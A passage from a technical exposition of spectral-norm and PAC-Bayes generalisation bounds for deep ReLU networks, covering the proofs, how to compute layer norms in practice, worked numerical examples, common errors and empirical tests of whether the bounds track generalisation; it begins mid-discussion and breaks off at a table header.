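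This bound also depends on width indirectly, through the ratio ‖W_iᵀ‖_(2,1)/‖W_i‖. With M_i = 0 this ratio lies between 1 and h, so the correction factor lies between L^(3/2) and h · L^(3/2). Even with the largest correction factor, the bound can be much smaller than bounds that use the product of the Frobenius norms, because that product can be h^(L/2) times the product of the spectral norms. For five layers of width 1,000, h^(L/2) is about 32 million and h · L^(3/2) is about 11,000. The lecture notes nevertheless describe the spectral bound as loose in practice.

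Other norms can give tighter bounds for particular matrices. Yang compares the spectral norm with the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which appears in another family of bounds. A matrix with a single column of ones and a matrix with a single row of ones both have spectral norm √h, but the largest row sum is 1 for the first and h for the second. Either type of bound can therefore be exponentially tighter than the other in a deep network, depending on the weights.

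The dependence on depth is the most disputed of the three. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir object that the factor L^(3/2) is unavoidable, because no ratio in the sum can be less than 1. Yang replies that L^(3/2) no longer appears if the spectral norms are moved inside the sum, which then contains terms of the form ‖W_iᵀ‖_(2,1) times the spectral norms of the other layers. This does not change the value of the bound. Each term is still at least the full product of the spectral norms, so the objection stands when M_i = 0. It fails for other reference matrices. For example, if every layer of a residual network stays close enough to the identity, the ratios ‖W_iᵀ − I‖_(2,1)/‖W_i‖ can be far below 1, and the correction factor can be smaller than L^(3/2). It is also unclear whether any bound of this kind needs the correction factor, since Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound contains only the product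 of the spectral norms.

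## Deriving a similar bound by perturbing the weights

Neyshabur and colleagues obtain nearly the same bound without a cover. They add Gaussian noise to the trained weights, apply a PAC-Bayes theorem to the noisy network, and use the margin to transfer the result to the network without noise. Their network has L weight matrices, ReLUs between them and no bias terms, and every possible input has norm at most B.

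### How far a change in the weights moves the output

Write w for all the trained weights together, u for a change to them, and U_i for the part of u that changes W_i. The perturbation lemma states that if ‖U_i‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖/L for every layer, then every input x satisfies

‖f_{w+u}(x) − f_w(x)‖ ≤ e · B · ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · Σ_i ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖.

For the proof, let a_i be the output of layer i before the ReLU φ, let a_i′ be the same vector in the perturbed network, and let Δ_i = ‖a_i′ − a_i‖. Then

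a_i′ − a_i = (W_i + U_i)(φ(a_{i−1}′) − φ(a_{i−1})) + U_i φ(a_{i−1}),

where the first layer has x in place of φ(a_0). The first term is the error from earlier layers, which layer i can enlarge by a factor of at most ‖W_i‖ + ‖U_i‖ ≤ (1 + 1/L)‖W_i‖. The second term is the new error that U_i introduces. It acts on a vector whose length is at most B times the product of the earlier spectral norms. Therefore

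Δ_i ≤ (1 + 1/L) · ‖W_i‖ · Δ_{i−1} + ‖U_i‖ · B · (product of ‖W_j‖ over j < i).

Divide both sides by B times the product of ‖W_j‖ over j ≤ i, and write D_i for the left side after the division. This leaves

D_i ≤ (1 + 1/L) · D_{i−1} + ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖, with D_0 = 0.

The later layers multiply each ratio ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖ by 1 + 1/L at most L − 1 times. Since (1 + 1/L)^L < e, the lemma follows.

The covering proof uses almost the same induction. The extra factor e appears here because the later layers, which magnify the error, are perturbed too.

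Suppose a network has ten layers of spectral norm 1, B = 1, and every layer's weights change by a matrix of spectral norm 0.001. The lemma then limits the change in the output to 0.027. If the layers have spectral norm 2 instead, the limit for the same changes is 13.9. The condition ‖U_i‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖/L excludes no useful cases, because if every layer changed by the maximum allowed, the lemma's limit would already exceed the largest output the network can produce.

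### From random weights to the trained weights

McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem of 2003 concerns the noisy network. Fix a prior before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, all trained weights w and all noise distributions satisfy

average error of f_{w+u} on new data ≤ average training error of f_{w+u} + 2√(2(KL + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)),

where the averages are over the noise. The inequality also holds for the margin error at a threshold fixed in advance.

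To reach the trained weights, Neyshabur and colleagues require that, with probability at least ½, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. They then discard the noise that fails this test and keep the rest as a new distribution. Under the noise that remains, the difference between any two scores changes by less than γ/2. Two things follow:

- If the trained network misclassifies a new example, the noisy network gives that example a margin of at most γ/2.
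- If the noisy network gives a training example a margin of at most γ/2, the trained network gives it a margin of at most γ.

The trained network's error on new data is therefore at most the noisy network's margin error at γ/2 on new data. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds this by the noisy network's margin error at γ/2 on the training data, plus the KL term. That training error is at most the trained network's margin error at γ on the same data.

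Discarding noise changes the KL divergence, but not by much. Let Z ≥ ½ be the probability of the noise that remains. The original divergence splits as

KL = Z · KL_kept + (1 − Z) · KL_discarded − H(Z),

where H(Z) ≤ ln 2 is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Z. Since KL_discarded cannot be negative, KL_kept ≤ (KL + H(Z))/Z ≤ 2·KL + 2 ln 2. Substituting this gives Lemma 1 of the paper:

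error on new data ≤ training margin error at γ + 4√((KL + ln(6m/δ))/(m − 1)).

The condition on the noise must hold for every possible input, not only the training inputs, because the argument starts from an unseen example. The bound therefore includes a worst-case quantity such as the product of the spectral norms. Nagarajan develops another conversion, valid for any classifier, that makes fuller use of a network's resilience to noise. *PAC-Bayesian Transportation Bound* (2019) reaches the same rate as Neyshabur and colleagues without assuming a margin loss, and its bounds apply to both the noisy and the noiseless network.

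### How much noise the margin allows

Suppose for now that every layer has the same spectral norm β and that we know β in advance. Let the prior be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ for every weight, and let the noise have the same σ. A larger σ makes the KL term smaller, so we want the largest σ that Lemma 1 allows.

The perturbation lemma needs the spectral norm of a random matrix. An inequality that Tropp published in 2012 states that

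probability that ‖U_i‖ > t ≤ 2h · exp(−t²/(2hσ²)).

Adding up the failure probabilities of the L layers and setting the total to ½ gives t = σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). With probability at least ½, every ‖U_i‖ is at most this large, and the output moves by at most e · B · β^(L−1) · L · σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). Setting this equal to γ/4 gives

σ = γ / (4√2 · e · L · B · β^(L−1) · √(h ln(4Lh))).

As before, the KL divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², which gives

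KL = Σ_i ‖W_i‖_F² / (2σ²) = (16e² · B² · L² · h ln(4Lh) / γ²) · β^(2L) · Σ_i ‖W_i‖_F²/β².

This already has the form of the final bound, because β^(2L) is the squared product of the spectral norms. The factor L² comes from adding the effects of L noisy layers, and the factor h comes from the size of the noise, since the spectral norm of a random h × h matrix grows like √h.

The factor ln(4Lh) can be avoided. For ten layers of width 1,000, Tropp's inequality gives a bound of 4.6σ√h on the spectral norm, while the typical value is about 2σ√h. A sharper standard inequality for Gaussian matrices bounds the norm by σ(2√h + t) with probability at least 1 − exp(−t²/2). Using it would replace h ln(Lh) with a term of order h + ln L.

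### A prior that does not know the trained weights

The value of σ above depends on β, which we know only after training. We can therefore use it for the noise but not for the prior, which must not depend on the trained weights. Giving the two different standard deviations would add a term to the KL divergence for every weight. If the prior's σ were twice that of the noise, the divergence for a network with a million weights would grow by 318,000, far more than the 50,000 training examples of CIFAR-10 could offset.

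Neyshabur and colleagues first replace the layers' unknown spectral norms with a single number, their geometric mean β = (‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_L‖)^(1/L). The ReLU rescaling mentioned earlier lets them give every layer spectral norm β without changing the function, the product of the spectral norms or any ratio ‖W_i‖_F/‖W_i‖.

The rescaling also makes the bound smaller. Take two layers with spectral norms 10 and 0.1 and equal ratios ‖W_i‖_F/‖W_i‖. Noise of equal size in both layers is much larger relative to the weights of the layer with the smaller norm, so σ has to be small, while the layer with the larger norm makes the sum of squared weights large. Rescaling both norms to 1 makes the KL term about 1,275 times smaller. Networks with tanh units or residual connections do not allow this rescaling, so a proof for them needs another way to handle the unknown norms, such as a grid over a different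 single quantity computed from those norms.

The next step is to fix a grid of values β̃ in advance, prove the bound for each with its own prior, and split δ among them. The grid is fine enough if some β̃ lies within β/L of β, because β̃^(L−1) is then within a factor e of β^(L−1). Replacing β with β̃ raises the constant in the formula for σ from 4√2 · e ≈ 15.4 to 42.

The grid can be finite because the bound is trivially true for extreme values of β. If β^L < γ/(2B), all scores are so small that no margin exceeds γ, so the margin error is 100%. If β^L > γ√m/(2B), the complexity term exceeds 1. About L · m^(1/(2L)) grid points cover the range between these extremes. For ten layers and 50,000 examples, that is about 17 points, which add only ln 17 ≈ 2.8 to the logarithm in Lemma 1.

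The lower end of the range also ensures that the noise satisfies the perturbation lemma's condition ‖U_i‖ ≤ β/L, which is not verified in the original proof. With the chosen σ, this condition requires β^L to be at least about 0.09γ/B, which is true throughout the range.

### The bound and what it assumes

For a threshold γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, all ReLU networks of the given architecture satisfy

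error on new data ≤ training margin error at γ + O( √( B² L² h ln(Lh) · Π_i ‖W_i‖² · Σ_i (‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖²) / (γ² m) + ln(Lm/δ)/m ) ).

The printed theorem also divides ln(Lm/δ) by γ². The proof does not support this for γ > 1, because the factor 1/γ² comes from the KL term, and Lemma 1 adds the logarithm to that term without dividing it by γ².

This bound makes two stronger assumptions than Theorem 1.1 of Bartlett and colleagues. Theorem 1.1 holds for all γ at once, but here choosing γ after training requires a second grid. B must also bound the norm of every possible input, whereas Theorem 1.1 uses the norms of the training inputs. The O hides a constant of about 323 in front of the main term, if we take the square root of each factor and replace ln(Lh) with ln(4Lh).

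Neyshabur and colleagues also ask when such a bound could improve on counting parameters. For L layers of width h, the best parameter-counting bound is of order √(L²h²/m), up to logarithms. Suppose all layers have equal norms and the product of the spectral norms times B/γ is about 1, which is close to the best case. The new bound is then smaller only if (‖W_i‖_F/‖W_i‖)² is below about h/L, which is 100 for ten layers of width 1,000. At that width, the squared ratio is 1,000 for an orthogonal matrix and about 250 for a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, so the weights need some structure, such as low rank, for the new bound to be smaller.

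### Comparing the two bounds

When Neyshabur and colleagues first posted their proof, neither bound was always better. The covering bound used the ℓ1 norm, which is h‖W_i‖_F for a matrix whose entries all have the same size, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound has √h‖W_i‖_F. The covering bound was therefore larger for dense weights and smaller for extremely sparse ones. Bartlett and colleagues then replaced the ℓ1 norm with the (2,1) norm and argued that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the PAC-Bayes bound "never improves" on the new covering bound. Neyshabur and colleagues accept this in the later version of their paper.

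The argument compares the correction factors, since both bounds contain B/(γ√m) and the product of the spectral norms. It uses two inequalities:

- ‖Wᵀ‖_(2,1) ≤ √h · ‖W‖_F for a matrix with at most h rows. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for the lengths of the rows.
- (Σ_i α_i^(2/3))^(3/2) ≤ L · (Σ_i α_i²)^(1/2) for L nonnegative numbers α_i. This follows from Jensen's inequality.

Setting α_i = √h · ‖W_i‖_F/‖W_i‖ gives

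[Σ_i (‖W_iᵀ‖_(2,1)/‖W_i‖)^(2/3)]^(3/2) ≤ L√h · [Σ_i ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖²]^(1/2).

The right side is the correction factor of the PAC-Bayes bound. The two sides are equal when all h rows of every matrix have the same length and all layers have the same ratio.

The second inequality shows how much the bound loosens when all layers are treated alike. In the earlier ten-layer example, the factor of 10,003 from dividing the permitted error equally equals L · (Σ_i α_i²)^(1/2). The PAC-Bayes proof makes the same equal division because it gives every layer the same noise level. Choosing a separate σ for each layer would recover the smaller form but require a larger grid.

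The PAC-Bayes bound can still be smaller when explicit constants are included. For a network with ten layers of width 1,000, 50,000 examples, and weights for which the two correction factors are equal, the coefficient of the main term is about 1,050 in the PAC-Bayes bound, compared with about 5,900 in Lemma A.8 of the covering proof and about 2,000 with Yang's improved constant. Unequal rows or layers can easily reverse this order.

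According to *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019), the benefit of converting PAC-Bayes bounds to deterministic predictors is unclear, because Rademacher complexity gives finer bounds for such predictors. For ordinary ReLU networks, the comparison above mostly supports this view. Still, the PAC-Bayes proof has the advantage of being easy to adapt, because Lemma 1 applies to any predictor with real-valued scores, and only the perturbation lemma, the rescaling and the grid depend on the architecture. Researchers who wanted a bound for adversarial training or graph networks could therefore start by proving a new perturbation lemma.

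### Letting the noise differ by direction

Equal noise on every weight ignores the fact that some changes to the weights affect the output much more than others. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* instead uses noise with covariance σ²V, where V is a positive definite matrix. It describes the network's response with a sensitivity matrix A, which must satisfy

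largest change in any score ≤ ‖Au‖

for every possible input. Yi (2026), in *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks*, applies the same idea to graph networks.

Lemma 1 now requires ‖Au‖ < γ/4 with probability at least ½. Since Au is a vector, the proof no longer has to bound the spectral norm of a random matrix or account for a separate failure probability for each layer, and the factor ln(Lh) disappears. The mean of ‖Au‖² is σ² · Tr(AVAᵀ), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The paper uses a tail inequality to show that ‖Au‖² is at most 4.05 times its mean with probability at least ½. Markov's inequality would give a smaller factor of 2.

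For a network with p weights, the KL divergence is

KL = ½ · (‖w‖²/σ² + Tr V − ln det V − p).

Choosing V to minimise an upper bound on this gives V = (I + c · AᵀA)^(−1), with c proportional to ‖w‖²/γ². The noise is therefore weakest in the directions that affect the output most.

The perturbation lemma gives the simplest choice of A, which for layer i is the identity matrix times e · √L · B · (product of ‖W_j‖ over j ≠ i). The proof is rigorous, but the resulting bound has h² in place of h ln(Lh), because ‖Au‖ measures the noise by its Frobenius norm, which is about σh, whereas its spectral norm is only about 2σ√h. For ten layers of width 1,000, this makes the bound about ten times larger. At width 10, it would be smaller than the h ln(Lh) version only with more than about 2,200 layers.

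The directional noise does not improve this result, because the proof replaces Tr(AVAᵀ) by the larger Tr(AAᵀ) before choosing σ. For that σ, V = I gives the smallest KL divergence, since Tr V − ln det V − p is zero for V = I and positive for every other V. The noise does not improve the paper's low-rank bound either, so any improvement there has to come from the choice of A.

For fully connected networks, the low-rank bound shrinks the bound most. A classifier with K classes outputs K scores, so for one input and very small weight changes, only K directions in a layer's weights affect the output. If A contains just these directions, the factor h ln(Lh) becomes K. For the same ten layers of width 1,000, this makes the bound about 30 times smaller with ten classes, but only about three times smaller with 1,000 classes.

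However, the proof has two gaps. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion and drops the remainder, although the noise is not infinitesimal. It also takes the K directions from the derivative at one input x, while Lemma 1 requires a single A that works for all inputs. The second gap is serious even when the Taylor expansion is exact, as it is for a one-layer network f(x) = Wx. Suppose this network has 1,000 inputs and ten classes. For a fixed x of norm B, the noise changes the whole score vector by about σB√10 ≈ 3.2σB, but for the worst x of that norm, it changes a single score by about σB√1,000 ≈ 32σB. The low-rank argument would therefore permit about ten times too much noise, and the factor K remains unproved.

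For convolutional layers, the framework uses the fact that one filter with k coefficients determines the whole weight matrix. The version without circular padding uses the perturbation lemma instead of the Taylor expansion. Its bound has k in place of h ln(Lh), and the squared Euclidean norm of the filter in place of ‖W_i‖_F². But the trace calculation does not account for each coefficient appearing about h times in the matrix, so the argument as printed supports only a factor of kh. A concentration inequality for the spectral norm, which the framework replaces, would reduce this factor to k, up to a logarithm.

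## Computing the bound for a trained network

To compute the bound, we need the norms of the training inputs, two norms of each layer's weight matrix, and the network's margins on the training examples. The layers take the most work because the theorem applies to a chain of matrices with fixed nonlinearities between them, and we first have to write convolutions, batch normalisation and skip connections in that form.

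### Inputs and dense layers

‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared norms, computed on the inputs exactly as the network receives them, after any rescaling. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so its norm is at most about 55 if the values run from 0 to 1, and 255 times larger if they run from 0 to 255. The number m counts only independent examples, so ten shifted copies of one picture count as one.

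The theorem assumes a network without bias terms, but we can absorb a bias vector b into the weights by appending a constant 1 to the layer's input. The weight matrix becomes [W b; 0 1], whose last row passes the 1 on to the next layer. The bound then uses the norms of these enlarged matrices and inputs.

For a dense layer a few thousand units wide, a standard singular value routine gives the spectral norm. For larger layers, power iteration takes less computation. It starts with a random vector x, then repeatedly replaces x with WᵀWx and rescales it to length 1. At each step, the estimate of ‖W‖ is ‖Wx‖/‖x‖. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), starting from (1, 0), the first three estimates are 5, 6.672 and 6.7077, and the true value is √45 ≈ 6.7082.

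These estimates approach the norm from below, since no vector is stretched by more than ‖W‖. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that stopping early always gives an underestimate, which cannot serve as an upper bound on the norm. The errors also multiply across layers, so underestimating the norm by 1% in each of 20 layers makes the product about 18% too small.

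Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, squares the result repeatedly, and takes the matching root of the Frobenius norm. For the same matrix it gives 7.07, 6.73 and 6.7083. Ten steps come within 0.4% of the true norm for any matrix with up to 1,000 rows. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) extended the method to zero-padded convolutions in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*. They tested it on random 3 × 3 kernels with up to 32 channels, for which they could still compute the exact norm. Power iteration could remain below the true norm even after 100 steps.

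### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small kernel over an image, but it is a linear map from all input values to all output values. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels in and out, the matrix of this map is 65,536 × 65,536. The theorem uses the norms of this matrix.

A common shortcut is to reshape the kernel into a small matrix with one row per output channel and use that matrix's spectral norm, but this can underestimate the convolution's norm. For example, a single 3 × 3 filter of ones becomes a row of nine ones, which has norm 3. If the image wraps around at the edges, convolving with this filter makes a constant image nine times as bright, so the convolution's norm is 9.

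*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) proves inequalities that imply that, at stride 1, the spectral norm of the reshaped kernel never exceeds the layer's true spectral norm and is smaller by at most a factor of the square root of the number of kernel positions. For a 3 × 3 kernel, that factor is 3, so over ten such layers the product of the reshaped norms could be too small by a factor of 3^10 ≈ 59,000.

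Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, compute the exact norm with two lines of NumPy code. A convolution that wraps around at the edges acts on each spatial frequency separately. A Fourier transform of the kernel therefore replaces the large matrix with one small matrix per frequency, and the norm is the largest singular value among them. The example above has 1,024 of these matrices, each 64 × 64.

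The method is exact only for wrap-around padding and stride 1, where the kernel moves one pixel at a time. For zero padding with a k × k kernel, we can run the same code for an image whose side is k − 1 pixels longer. The result is an upper bound, because the zero-padded convolution is the same as applying the larger wrap-around convolution to an image with a border of zeros and keeping only some of the outputs. The same bound holds for larger strides, which only discard more outputs.

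Power iteration also works for any padding or stride, without building the matrix. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) carries out each step by automatic differentiation. When f(x) = Wx + b, the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² is WᵀWx, the product each step needs. Subtracting f(0) removes the bias.

Grishina and colleagues' bound is the kernel's norm as a four-dimensional array times the square root of the number of kernel positions. It does not depend on the image size. They tested it on a ResNet18, a residual network with 20 convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet. The layers' exact norms ranged from 1.22 to 16.26. The bound was 1.82 times the exact norm in the first layer and at most 1.43 times the exact norm elsewhere. An older bound based on four reshapings of the kernel was up to 3.5 times the exact norm.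 If the layers formed a single chain, the overestimates would multiply to a factor of about 15 for the new bound and 940 for the older one.

The (2,1) norm must also be that of the large matrix. Each output pixel in each channel corresponds to one row, whose length is that of the channel's filter, or slightly less at a zero-padded edge. If 64 filters of length 0.5 produce a 32 × 32 output, the sum over rows is 65,536 · 0.5 = 32,768, whereas the reshaped kernel would give 32. The theorem does not take into account that all these rows share the same few weights.

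### Batch normalisation, pooling and skip connections

In a trained network, batch normalisation is a fixed map that multiplies channel i by g_i/√v_i, where g_i is a learned gain and v_i is the stored variance, and then adds a constant. Gouk and colleagues show that this map on its own has spectral norm max |g_i|/√v_i.

We should merge batch normalisation with the adjacent convolution and take the norm of the combined map, because the product of the separate norms overestimates it when one map partly undoes the other. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' method works on such combinations directly. We should also merge any other linear maps with no nonlinearity between them, which reduces the number of layers.

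Max-pooling counts as part of the nonlinearity. Gouk and colleagues give it a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is too small when the pooling regions overlap. With 3 × 3 regions and a stride of 2, one pixel can lie in four regions, so the constant is √4 = 2.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, correct two other Lipschitz constants in the literature. The sigmoid has constant ¼ and the softmax ½, where earlier papers used 1 for both. The old values still give valid bounds, but looser ones. It is best to leave out the softmax at the end of a classifier and compute margins from the scores that enter it.

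A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + B·ReLU(Ax). Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + ‖A‖·‖B‖, because Lipschitz constants multiply under composition and add under addition. This is not enough for the theorem, which needs a chain of matrices. We can build one by carrying a copy of x along:

- The matrix [A; I], with A stacked on top of the identity, produces Ax and x.
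- The nonlinearity applies the ReLU to Ax and leaves x unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.
- The matrix [B I] multiplies the ReLU's output by B and adds x.

The matrices [A; I] and [B I] have spectral norms √(‖A‖² + 1) and √(‖B‖² + 1). If ‖A‖ = ‖B‖ = 2, the product of these norms is 5, which equals 1 + ‖A‖‖B‖. With reference matrices [0; I] and [0 I], only A and B contribute to the (2,1) norms.

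### Reference matrices and the threshold γ

For layers without skip connections, we take the reference matrices to be zero or the random starting weights, saved before training. Weights pretrained on other data are also allowed, as long as none of the m training examples influenced them. We can also compute R for k candidates fixed in advance and keep the smallest value, which adds only ln k under the last square root of the bound.

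Given R, we can choose γ by computing the margin of every training example and trying each of these values. The bound is the training margin error at γ plus c/γ, where c stands for everything else in the complexity term. For example, if c = 0.1 and 2% of the margins are at most 0.5, 10% at most 1 and 40% at most 2, the sum is 0.22 at γ = 0.5, 0.20 at γ = 1 and 0.45 at γ = 2, so γ = 1 is the best of the three. The explicit versions of the bound allow us to replace the margin error with the average ramp loss, which is never larger.

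We can use Theorem 1.1 to search over γ after training because, with probability at least 1 − δ, its bound holds for every γ at once. Lemma A.8 and the PAC-Bayes bound as printed do not justify this search.

Bartlett and colleagues compare networks or datasets by plotting the whole distribution of normalised margins instead of choosing one γ. They normalise each margin by dividing it by R‖X‖_F/m.

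### A three-layer example

Take three layers of width 100 with ReLUs. Each weight matrix has spectral norm 2 and 100 rows of length 0.4, so its Frobenius norm is √(100 · 0.16) = 4 and its (2,1) norm is 100 · 0.4 = 40. (A matrix with four singular values equal to 2 and the rest zero can have these norms.) There are 50,000 training inputs of norm 1, γ = 1 and the reference matrices are zero. Then:

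- The product of the spectral norms is 2³ = 8.
- Each ratio is 40/2 = 20, so the correction factor is (3 · 20^(2/3))^(3/2) = 20 · 3^(3/2) ≈ 103.9.
- The spectral complexity is R = 8 · 103.9 ≈ 831.
- ‖X‖_F = √50,000 ≈ 223.6, so the complexity term before constants and logarithms is 831 · 223.6/50,000 ≈ 3.7.

Lemma A.8 multiplies this by 72 · ln 200 · ln 50,000 ≈ 4,130, which gives about 15,000. At this width, the two repairs to the lemma's proof described earlier could raise this to about 17,000. Yang's version, which we need for norms measured after training, gives about 42,000.

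For comparison, the parameter-counting expression √(p/m), without its constant, is 0.77 for this network, which has 30,000 weights. The network is too small for a norm-based bound to have an advantage.

The complexity term of Lemma A.8 falls below 1 at about 10^14 examples. This number is so large partly because the proof, for convenience, sets the finest distance in Dudley's integral to 1/m. Using the best distance reduces it to about 3 × 10^11, or eight times that with both repairs.

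Increasing γ cannot make the bound informative. The network's output has length at most 8, so no margin exceeds 8√2 ≈ 11.3, and at γ = 11.3 the term is still about 1,400. Replacing the correction factor with its smallest possible value, 3^(3/2) ≈ 5.2, would reduce the term to about 68. For this depth, width and number of examples, and with zero reference matrices, no choice of weights could make Lemma A.8 informative.

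The PAC-Bayes expression of Neyshabur and colleagues is

√(3² · 100 · ln 300 · 8² · 12 / 50,000) ≈ 8.9,

where 12 is the sum of the three squared ratios (4/2)². Without ln 300 it would be 3.7, exactly as for the covering bound, because all rows have equal length and all layers are alike. With its explicit constant it is about 3,200, which is smaller than the value from Lemma A.8 but just as vacuous.

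The table shows how the result changes with the weights and the depth, keeping γ = 1.

| Network | Product of spectral norms | Correction factor | R | Term before constants and logarithms | Term in Lemma A.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, as above | 8 | 104 | 831 | 3.7 | 15,000 |
| All weights doubled | 64 | 104 | 6,650 | 30 | 123,000 |
| Spectral norms doubled, rows unchanged | 64 | 52 | 3,330 | 15 | 61,000 |
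| Four layers | 16 | 160 | 2,560 | 11 | 47,000 |
| Ten layers | 1,024 | 632 | 648,000 | 2,900 | 12 million |
| Ten layers, all weights halved | 1 | 632 | 632 | 2.8 | 12,000 |

Doubling all the weights multiplies both R and the margins by 8, so the increase cancels once we choose γ again. If the spectral norms double while the rows keep their length, each matrix has rank one. The ratios then halve and R grows only fourfold, but the margins may not grow with it. A fourth layer multiplies R by 2 · (4/3)^(3/2) ≈ 3.1. When the spectral norms are 1, R grows much more slowly with the depth L, only like L^(3/2).

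### Common mistakes

Most computing errors show up in a quick test on a simple matrix or a rescaled network.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Frobenius norms in the product of spectral norms | The identity matrix of width 100 gives 10 instead of 1. NumPy's matrix norm does this by default. In the example, the product becomes 64 instead of 8. |
| Column lengths instead of row lengths in the (2,1) norm | A matrix whose only non-zero row is 100 ones gives 100 instead of 10. PyTorch stores dense weights with one row per output, Keras with one column per output. |
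| Reshaped kernel instead of the convolution | The norm does not change with padding or stride, and some images grow by more than the supposed maximum. |
| Too few steps of power iteration | The norm keeps rising when the iteration continues. |
| Batch normalisation left out | Multiplying a convolution's weights by 10 and adjusting the stored mean and variance to match changes the bound but not the predictions. |
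| Unnormalised margins | Multiplying the last layer by 10 appears to improve the bound tenfold once γ is chosen again. |
| Augmented copies counted in m | Duplicating every training example lowers the bound. |
| Lemma A.8 applied to norms measured after training | The formula has the constant 72 and no allowance for a grid of norms. |

Published values can also differ because they use different norms in the correction factor. The figures in Bartlett and colleagues' paper use the ℓ1 norm, although their theorem uses the (2,1) norm. They report that the change made a negligible difference to their results, but the numerical scales of two plots are comparable only if both use the same norm.

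Theorem 1.1 covers every γ, so it remains valid when γ is tuned on test data, provided that the margin error still comes from the training set. A bound that fixes γ in advance loses its guarantee under such tuning. In either case, agreement between the bound and the test error is no longer independent evidence, and that agreement may disappear on a fresh test set.

Dropping the constants is the most misleading mistake, because the result can look like a meaningful error rate. Suppose the three-layer network started from weights pretrained on other data, and training moved every row by only 0.1. With the pretrained weights as reference matrices, the (2,1) norms fall from 40 to 10, and the complexity term before constants and logarithms falls to 0.93. This could be mistaken for a non-vacuous guarantee, but the term in Lemma A.8, which includes the constants and logarithms, is still about 3,800.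 Values without constants can be used to rank networks, but certifying an error rate requires an explicit formula with a stated δ.

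## Testing whether the bound tracks generalisation

The explicit bounds computed so far run into the thousands, so they give no useful guarantee for a particular network. They could still be larger for networks that generalise badly than for networks that generalise well, but only experiments can show whether they are. Valid bounds need not follow this pattern. If one network has a bound of 15,000 and a generalisation gap of 0.1, and another has a bound of 12,000 and a gap of 0.2, both bounds hold even though they rank the networks wrongly. A correlation would also not show that low spectral complexity causes good generalisation, because a single training choice can change both.

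### Random labels and harder datasets

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which is similar but has 100 categories) and MNIST (an easy set of handwritten digits). They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a step size of 0.01, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few training examples. They used no batch normalisation or regularisation and kept the same settings throughout, so differences between the results come from the data.

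On CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms followed the generalisation gap closely during training, with both true and random labels, while the Euclidean norm of all the weights did not. However, the product kept growing after the gap levelled off, and only dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

The main comparison used the distribution of normalised margins at the end of training. If one network's distribution lies further to the right than another's, fewer of its examples fall below any given threshold, so its bound is smaller. The distribution for MNIST lay far to the right of the one for CIFAR-10, the harder dataset. Random labels moved both distributions to the left, and the two ended up close together. These rankings all match how well the networks generalise.

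The result for CIFAR-100 is less clear, because its normalised margin distribution was in about the same place as that of CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100. But a network trained on random labels for ten classes has a generalisation gap of about 0.90, so unless the gap on CIFAR-100 was close to that, the tie is a ranking error.

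The normalised margins stabilised during training even though the weights kept growing. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, did not visibly change the normalised margins. This agrees with the earlier finding by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues that explicit regularisation improves test error only slightly.

Bartlett and colleagues also added uniform noise of scale 0.15 to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins. The predicted class changed for 5.86% of the images, compared with 0.04% for images with large margins. This result supports the idea that margins measure resistance to noise, but it does not test the spectral norms, because normalisation divides every margin within one network by the same number and so does not change which images have the smallest margins.

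### Ranking thousands of networks

The AlexNet experiments changed the data and kept the training method fixed. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) instead varied the training method and kept the data fixed. They warn that random labels alter a dataset artificially, so conclusions from experiments that use them may not carry over to ordinary training.

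"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" used three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The combinations gave 3^7 = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Each was trained to the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone would have predicted much of the networks' ranking by generalisation. Including repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, made up of photographs of house numbers, the study trained more than 10,000 networks and tested how well more than 40 measures predicted generalisation.

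Their first statistic, Kendall's τ, is the share of all pairs of networks that the measure orders the same way as the gap, minus the share it orders the opposite way. If three networks have gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a measure gives them 5, 9 and 7, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = 1/3. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and an uninformative one about 0.

τ does not distinguish between the settings that produced the networks, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out, so Jiang and colleagues added a second statistic, Ψ. To calculate it, they compute τ within groups of networks that differ in a single setting, then average over the groups and over the seven settings. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and at random otherwise would have τ = 0.36 but Ψ = 0.11.

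| Measure | τ, CIFAR-10 | Ψ, CIFAR-10 | τ, SVHN | Ψ, SVHN |
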